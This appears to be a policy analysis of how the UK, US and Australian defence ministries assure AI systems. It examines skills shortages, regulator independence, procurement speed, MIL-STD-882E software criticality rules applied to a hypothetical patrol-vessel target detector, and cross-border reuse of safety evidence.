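The Defence Committee found little information about which AI skills the ministry thinks it needs. Witnesses said knowledgeable people were scattered across the organisation and pay was well below the market rate. The ministry told the committee that some specialists could now earn up to £18,000 more a year. Most of this evidence dates from early 2024, and some came from companies that sell AI to the armed forces. But the ministry's own officers, who had no product to sell, also named the shortage of qualified people as their biggest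 challenge in 2025.

Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 individuals or groups from government and industry between August and October 2025. Participants described "pockets of excellence" in the ministry's technical testing and legal review, but called its ability to assess AI "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues see assurance as halting progress towards delivery. Others complained about suppliers judging the safety of their own products.

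Hiring independent testers would reduce that conflict of interest, but no established certification scheme identifies good testing companies. A team that cannot judge the detector may therefore be unable to judge the company it hires to test it. One interviewee suggested that the government should set the criteria and thresholds, contractors should test against them, and the government should then validate the system, either directly or through another company. This seems sensible, but somebody in government would still have to know that the detector needs a separate threshold for night.

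Karner and colleagues set out to help the assurance market grow, and they interviewed some of the companies that would benefit. Their small sample is good evidence of the kinds of problem that exist, but not of how common each is. Their finding on skills is the most convincing because it agrees with those of the committee and the ministry.

Much of an assessor's work doesn't require expertise in neural networks. A navigator could have spotted the shortage of night encounters, and a statistician could have worked out the 22%. But finding leakage between the training and test images requires experience in machine learning. A small team with all three skills would probably find more faults than one AI specialist with no experience at sea.

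Buyers need some of this knowledge too. CSIS reports that the ministry has developed a course called "How to buy AI", but judges that current training cannot keep pace with the number of purchases ahead. CSIS recommends basic training for all procurement officers, because suppliers increasingly put AI into products that buyers do not think of as AI.

### Whether the ministry can regulate itself

The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) is part of the Ministry of Defence, which it regulates. The ministry called it an "internal Regulator (where Defence has authority)" in the DSA's 2015 charter and "the independent regulator" in the 2023 charter. The 2023 charter also obliges the ministry to give the DSA enough resources, but the ministry decides how much is enough, and the Secretary of State can issue a new charter.

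There are good reasons to keep the regulator inside the ministry. Its inspectors can see secret test results, and many understand why a commander might need to sail at night. An outside body would need security clearance for its staff and would have to recruit AI experts from the same small pool. It might also end up relying on the ministry's explanations, as QinetiQ relied on BAE Systems in the Nimrod case.

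The Defence Safety Authority describes its assurance work as a way for the Secretary of State and the Defence Board to judge whether people are following the ministry's safety policy. It therefore works for the people at the top of the organisation it regulates. It does report bad news, though, including many limited ratings in its latest annual report.

A dispute over a system that the Secretary of State wants in service quickly would be a harder test of the DSA's independence. Criticising an organisation's paperwork does ministers little harm, whereas stopping a prominent AI project could embarrass them. The annual report is good evidence that the DSA will criticise, but weaker evidence that it would win such a dispute. The ministry can therefore regulate most of its activities with reasonable independence, but has the least independence when political pressure is strongest. Ministers could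 make the arrangement more credible by telling Parliament, in secret if necessary, whenever they overrule the regulator.

### Faster buying

That pressure is growing. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff from the Defence Secretary and other leaders, says the ministry must adopt AI faster than its adversaries and asks staff to "be bold". It also commits the ministry to responsible and ethical use. The ministry has set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce whose projects include swarms of uncrewed systems.

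Since April 2026 the ministry has also had a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. CSIS compares this with a previous average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, but that average includes large and complex equipment, so the comparison exaggerates the change for AI. Still, a model that took six years to buy would be obsolete by the time it arrived. If the new route mainly removes bidding rounds and paperwork, it need not reduce the evidence about safety.

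A faster contract does not shorten the time needed to collect evidence at sea. The 598 daytime encounters take 30 days and the 598 at night take another 30, which leaves one of the three months for everything else. If the team also needs evidence from fog, it may have to wait for another season. It cannot sensibly finish all this before it chooses a supplier.

The ministry can avoid the conflict by separating the decision to buy from the decision to use. CSIS recommends requiring evidence at each stage of a contract, in proportion to the risk. The supplier could deliver the detector in month three, and the squadron could use it only with lookouts on board until the night tests were complete. The ministry would need to hold back enough of the payment for this to work. If it had already paid £950,000 of a £1 million contract, the supplier would have little reason to fix any fault the night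 tests revealed.

The ministry also plans to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Fast tests could help buyers reject weak products before anyone spends money on sea trials. They are unlikely to replace those trials, because the detector's miss rate depends on its camera, the height of its mast and the local boats.

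If a delivery team buys quickly and tests later, the duty holder, in this case the squadron's commander, might have to refuse a vessel that the ministry has already paid for and announced. It would be better to show the commander the test plan before anyone signs the contract, while 30 more nights of trials can still be negotiated.

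## How United States and Australian defence rules ask for evidence

The company that makes the patrol vessel's detector may want to sell it to the United States and Australia as well as the UK. British rules mostly set a goal, such as a compelling safety case, and let the supplier decide how to reach it. American rules rely more on a list of analyses and tests for the contractor to complete, which is longer for more dangerous software. Regulators call the first approach goal-based and the second prescriptive. Australia sets goals but also lists solutions it will accept.

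### From severity to a list of tasks

The main US document is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. When a contract cites it, its definitions and general requirements become compulsory, and the programme office can add tasks by naming each one in the contract.

For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The Department of Defense does not let them rely on this method alone for software, because it considers the failure probability of a single software function very hard to determine. They follow four steps instead:

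1. Rate the severity of the accident. It is "catastrophic" if it could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is "critical" if, for example, it could put three people in hospital. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm.
2. Choose a software control category from 1 to 5, according to how much the software controls and what else could prevent the accident.
3. Look up the software criticality index for that combination.
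4. Carry out the tasks for that index, which make up the "level of rigour".

This matrix gives the index:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

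The index then determines the work:

| Index | What engineers analyse | Safety testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | No set analysis | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | None |

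If a programme leaves out a task, its manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the appropriate authority to accept the recorded risk. If the risk is serious or high, a user representative must formally agree first.

### A target detector under MIL-STD-882E

Suppose the US Navy puts a gun on the patrol vessel and retrains the detector to mark attacking boats as targets. If the network marks a fishing boat by mistake, the gun could kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. The control category depends on the rest of the system:

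- If the gun fires as soon as the network marks a target, the detector is autonomous and its index is 1.
- If the gun waits 15 seconds so that an operator can cancel the shot, the detector is semi-autonomous. Its index is still 1.
- If an operator must order every shot, and independent safeguards protect against each hazardous error, the detector is redundant fault tolerant. Its index is 2.

For software with an index of 1, the contractor must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code. Engineers can look for gaps and contradictions in the requirement to fire only at attacking boats. They can also study the architecture, for example to see whether one power failure could disable the cancel button but leave the gun active.

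Design and code analysis depend on somebody having written down how the software makes its decisions. Modified condition/decision coverage, a common method for code, uses tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the gun fires only when a target is marked, in range and authorised, four tests are enough. One has all three conditions true, and the other three each make a different condition false. This method works for the firing code but not for the network, whose output of "attacker" or "fishing boat" depends on its weights rather than on written conditions.

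Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that engineers probably cannot complete all the tasks for a learned function with an index of 1. They recommend giving the function less autonomy until better analysis methods exist. With an index of 2, the contractor no longer has to analyse the code.

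This makes the vessel safer only if the added safeguards are independent of the network. Suppose the network marks a fishing boat as an attacker once in 1,000 encounters. If operators watch the boat on their own camera and reject 95% of these false targets, the gun will fire at a fishing boat once in 20,000 encounters. If they see only the network's mark on a chart and reject 5%, it will fire at one about once in 1,050. An operator orders the shot in both cases, so a hurried reviewer could miss that the second arrangement lacks the redundant information category 3 requires. Even after a justified move to index 2, the contractor must still analyse the design, which is also difficult for a neural network.

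### Adapting the tasks to data and models

Nagy and Sivapragasam developed their ideas using a fictional delivery system. Two robots follow waypoints chosen by a learned mission planner, then use an image-recognition network to find the person who should receive their packages. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

A programme first has to decide which functions need special treatment. The slides *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) include any function that engineers build from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the possible cases. The target detector qualifies because engineers cannot photograph every boat. A simple formula fitted to 100 temperature readings would also qualify, so the definition could cover a lot of ordinary engineering software.

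*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) summarises 14 tasks that Nagy later proposed for AI. They follow the same sequence as 882E, from requirements through architecture, algorithm design and algorithm code to testing. The confidence a programme needs determines which tasks apply, and each task gives developers questions to consider about the function's safety and reliability.

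Green, a Navy engineer speaking in a personal capacity, also lists new analyses of the data. One is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could go wrong and what would follow. For example, if labellers marked every armed boat as an attacker, the target detector could learn to target coastguard vessels. Safety engineers would start examining the data set during the preliminary hazard analysis, and later hazard analyses would help to justify which data the programme acquires. This is close to the British argument for early evidence.

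The Army has been working on the same problem, and *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents a plan from its aviation and missile safety office that includes capturing and curating safety data. These proposals show what American safety engineers think is missing, but the Navy's example is invented, so it cannot show whether the new tasks would find more faults in a real weapon.

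### The unfinished revision

Air Force staff drafted a revision F of the standard in January 2021. Green reports that its cover letter called 882E's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft included AI in the software safety process, but its AI criticality matrix and index were still unfinished.

The Pentagon then set up a working group to decide whether to revise, replace or cancel 882E. US agencies must consider outside standards before writing their own. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 outside standards and found only one serious candidate, from SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no compulsory risk matrix and its wording would not bind contractors. Those reasons fit a system that depends on writing specific tasks into contracts.

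The Pentagon issued a smaller amendment, Change 1, in September 2023. Hales says it was meant to add the protection of civilians, and that the plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. The amendment is relevant to a target detector, but it does not help engineers analyse a network.

*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that the working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. If the group recommended a revision and a senior council approved it, the Air Force would publish revision F in increments and then plan a revision G. A standards catalogue still lists 882E with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current version and shows no revision F.

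The Pentagon has moved faster on using AI to write software, and introduced procedures for it on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). That is a separate problem, because engineers can still read and analyse code that an AI model has written.

### An American safety argument

Some Pentagon staff want programmes to argue from claims, as British suppliers do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each programme write an assurance case. Its main claim would be that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The case would therefore cover mission success, security and legal compliance as well as safety.

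The work has three phases. Developers first define the claims, the evidence each one needs, and who will review it. They then assess the system, fix problems and assess it again until the reviewers accept the case. After the system enters service, they monitor it, reassessing it at regular intervals and after major changes.

Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate reviews can miss a danger that involves more than one of them. A security team might try to break into the target detector's software without testing whether a pattern painted on a boat could fool the camera. A safety board might check that the gun's machinery is reliable without considering deliberate deception. A single argument would also let a contractor submit the same test report to several offices instead of repeating the test.

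The proposed framework leaves the methods, responsibilities and acceptable level of risk to each programme, and the paper acknowledges that programmes need more detail before they can use it. The paper says clear requirements should speed up development, which is plausible, but it reports no trial that tested this.

### Whether the buying rules cover AI

A contractor is more likely to produce evidence if the buyer's rules require it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. Lugo and Davis took two imaginary programmes through the pathway's planning phase, one for an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They then rated how well the pathway and related guidance covered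 five subjects for the AI system.

| Subject | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum content for records of origin, labelling and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Much of the detail is in supplementary guidance that a team may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and code |
| Support after delivery | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
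| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review in the pathway |

The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the weaknesses are specific to AI. If the Navy's gun fired at a fishing boat, investigators without the release record might not be able to tell whether faulty code, poisoned data or a tampered model caused it.

One analyst assigned all the ratings, so another expert might disagree with some of them. The analyst worked from documents collected in November 2025, which did not include 882E. A contract that cites 882E could add hazard analyses and safety tests, but the standard would not fill the gap on training data. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with a data annex that specifies what programmes must record about their training and evaluation data.

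### Australia's seaworthiness programme

The Australian Department of Defence's *Introduction to the Defence Seaworthiness Program* (2025) starts from the intended result, which is a vessel with the best chance of doing its job, with hazards eliminated or minimised so far as is reasonably practicable. The programme aims to give "justified confidence" that vessels are safe to operate and that crews operate them safely. UK duty holders rely on the same two judgements.

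Three authorities provide this confidence. One certifies a vessel's design, construction and maintenance, and another authorises its operation, including its crew and limits. The third, a flag administrator, registers the vessel and confirms that it meets both sets of rules. The vice admiral who oversees the programme appoints all three, so they are independent of the vessel's owner and operator but not of defence.

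The owner, usually a three-star officer, must first write an Operating and Support Intent, which defines what the vessel is for. If the intent covered only daytime patrols, the detector's supplier would not need evidence of how it performs at night. An owner who later wanted night patrols would have to change the intent, which would give the authorities a reason to ask for that evidence.

The rules for design and construction have three parts. Part 1 sets compulsory goals, Part 2 lists solutions that meet them, and Part 3 gives guidance on proposing alternatives. As a hypothetical example, Part 1 might require an uncrewed vessel to avoid collisions, and Part 2 might accept a particular radar standard. A supplier could fit that radar without defending the choice. If no listed solution covered a learned detector, the supplier would have to justify using the detector and get the authority's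 approval.

Horne, Grimley and colleagues called the rules prescriptive in 2024, in *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, while the Australian Department of Defence now calls the compulsory part goal-based. The descriptions may differ because the rules give suppliers detailed instructions if they choose a listed solution, but mainly a goal if they propose something new.

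### Uncrewed vessels in Australia

Horne and colleagues studied the previous seaworthiness system, which dated from 2017 and applied the same rules to uncrewed and crewed vessels. An uncrewed vessel not covered by a full seaworthiness case needed a safety case, a statement of its intended use and an entry in a register.

Maritime rules posed a difficulty because they often assume people are on board. Under one civilian law, a "defence vessel" must be "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". No court had decided whether an uncrewed vessel could qualify, although legal scholars thought it could. A vessel that did not qualify might also have to follow civilian safety rules. Every autonomous vessel under the civilian rules for domestic commercial vessels had so far needed an exemption.

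Horne and colleagues, who worked for the regulator, concluded that the defence system could work for autonomous vessels if regulators gave good guidance and stayed in close contact with those they regulated. Horne and colleagues knew the system well but were also judging their own organisation's work. The Australian Department of Defence has since decided that the old system was too broad to use as a regulatory framework, partly because of new technology.

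The new programme has a separate division of design rules for remote and autonomous vessels, and its operating regulations cover them too. In October 2025 the department was still developing these publications and planned to release them in stages.

Rules for autonomous vessels only partly overlap with rules for machine learning. An uncrewed vessel can follow fixed waypoints without any learned component, while a crewed frigate can carry a learned detector. If the rules required evidence about training data only for uncrewed vessels, the frigate's detector could be approved without it.

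### Tasks and goals compared

| Test | Set tasks, as in 882E | Goals and arguments, as in the UK and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability for suppliers | A supplier can list most of the analyses before it bids. | A supplier may learn late that the assessor wants something else. |
| Room for new methods | The programme must tailor the tasks or accept the risk of leaving some out. | A supplier can use any method it can justify. |
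| Ease of checking | An assessor can quickly see which tasks are complete. | An assessor has to understand the argument and look for its flaws. |
| Typical failure | The contractor ticks every box and misses the danger. | The supplier writes a persuasive case from weak evidence. |

The American approach is less predictable than it looks, because the index requires in-depth testing but doesn't specify how many tests to run. One bidder might price 600 encounters and another 6,000. Before starting work, a British or Australian supplier can remove much of its uncertainty by agreeing with the regulator on what evidence to provide.

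Rules that set goals have a clear advantage when the technology is new, because a team can argue from its training data and independent tests without waiting for the standard to be rewritten. American engineers have known since at least 2021 that some of the tasks their rules require do not suit neural networks, but the rules still require them.

Prescribed tasks are easier to check, which matters when assessors are scarce, as in the UK. But such tasks have little track record with learned models, so an assessor could confirm that the contractor completed them all and still know little about whether the network recognises fishing boats.

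Requiring an argument does not guarantee a better result, as the Nimrod safety case showed. For learned systems, the best rule is probably a goal plus a short list of compulsory tasks. The list should cover work that a supplier might otherwise skip and could not do later, such as recording where the data came from and keeping the verification images away from the developers. JSP 936 already makes some of these tasks compulsory.

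### Reusing evidence in another country

One country can reuse another's test results more easily than the decisions based on them. If Australia bought the same network, camera and computer that the UK had tested, it could reuse the results for similar waters and craft. It would need new tests for surf skis or tropical light if the British images included neither.

The flag administrator can recognise another authority's compliance arrangements "in part or in full", and the Australian Department of Defence names the UK and the United States as examples. The programme's motto is "as international as possible and as Australian as necessary". Recognition is optional, however, and a certificate for a vessel in the English Channel would not be a good reason to skip tests in the Torres Strait.

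Completed American tasks can become evidence in a British safety case. If a contractor has analysed the steering code for an index of 1, a UK supplier can cite the results and explain which claim they support. Using a British safety case in an American programme is harder. The safety case might justify the network without a code analysis, but an American programme that required that analysis would still have to record a high risk or get approval for different tasks.

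Shared standards reduce this translation work. For software analysis, the Department of Defense refers engineers to NATO guidance on computers that control munitions. British assessors can use the same guidance. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how a car safety standard can support work under 882E. The UK lets suppliers propose civil standards for software, so evidence gathered under such a standard could serve both countries.

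Risk ratings do not transfer directly between the UK and the United States. Suppose 20 vessels each have a 1% chance per year of a fatal collision and serve for 25 years. On the UK ministry's standard matrix, a 1% yearly chance is in the lowest likelihood band. But the fleet would have five fatal collisions on average over that period. Under 882E, an accident that "will occur several times" in a fleet is "occasional", and the risk is high if the accident could kill someone. The two countries should therefore exchange the estimated collision rate and the number of vessels rather than their risk ratings.

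The decision to accept a risk needs even more care. Under 882E, a programme that cannot eliminate a hazard should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. A British duty holder must show that any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If an American programme rejected a $2 million backup camera because it had run out of money, the UK could reuse the test results but would have to reconsider whether to buy the camera.

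Sometimes an ally cannot get the evidence at all. Under 882E, the US government receives rights to the data in a programme's hazard tracking system and to related studies and test results. Those rights help an American programme office, but secrecy or export controls may still keep the records from the British or Australian government. A buyer that receives only a certificate cannot check whether the tests covered its own waters, so it should negotiate access to the underlying results before agreeing to rely on them.
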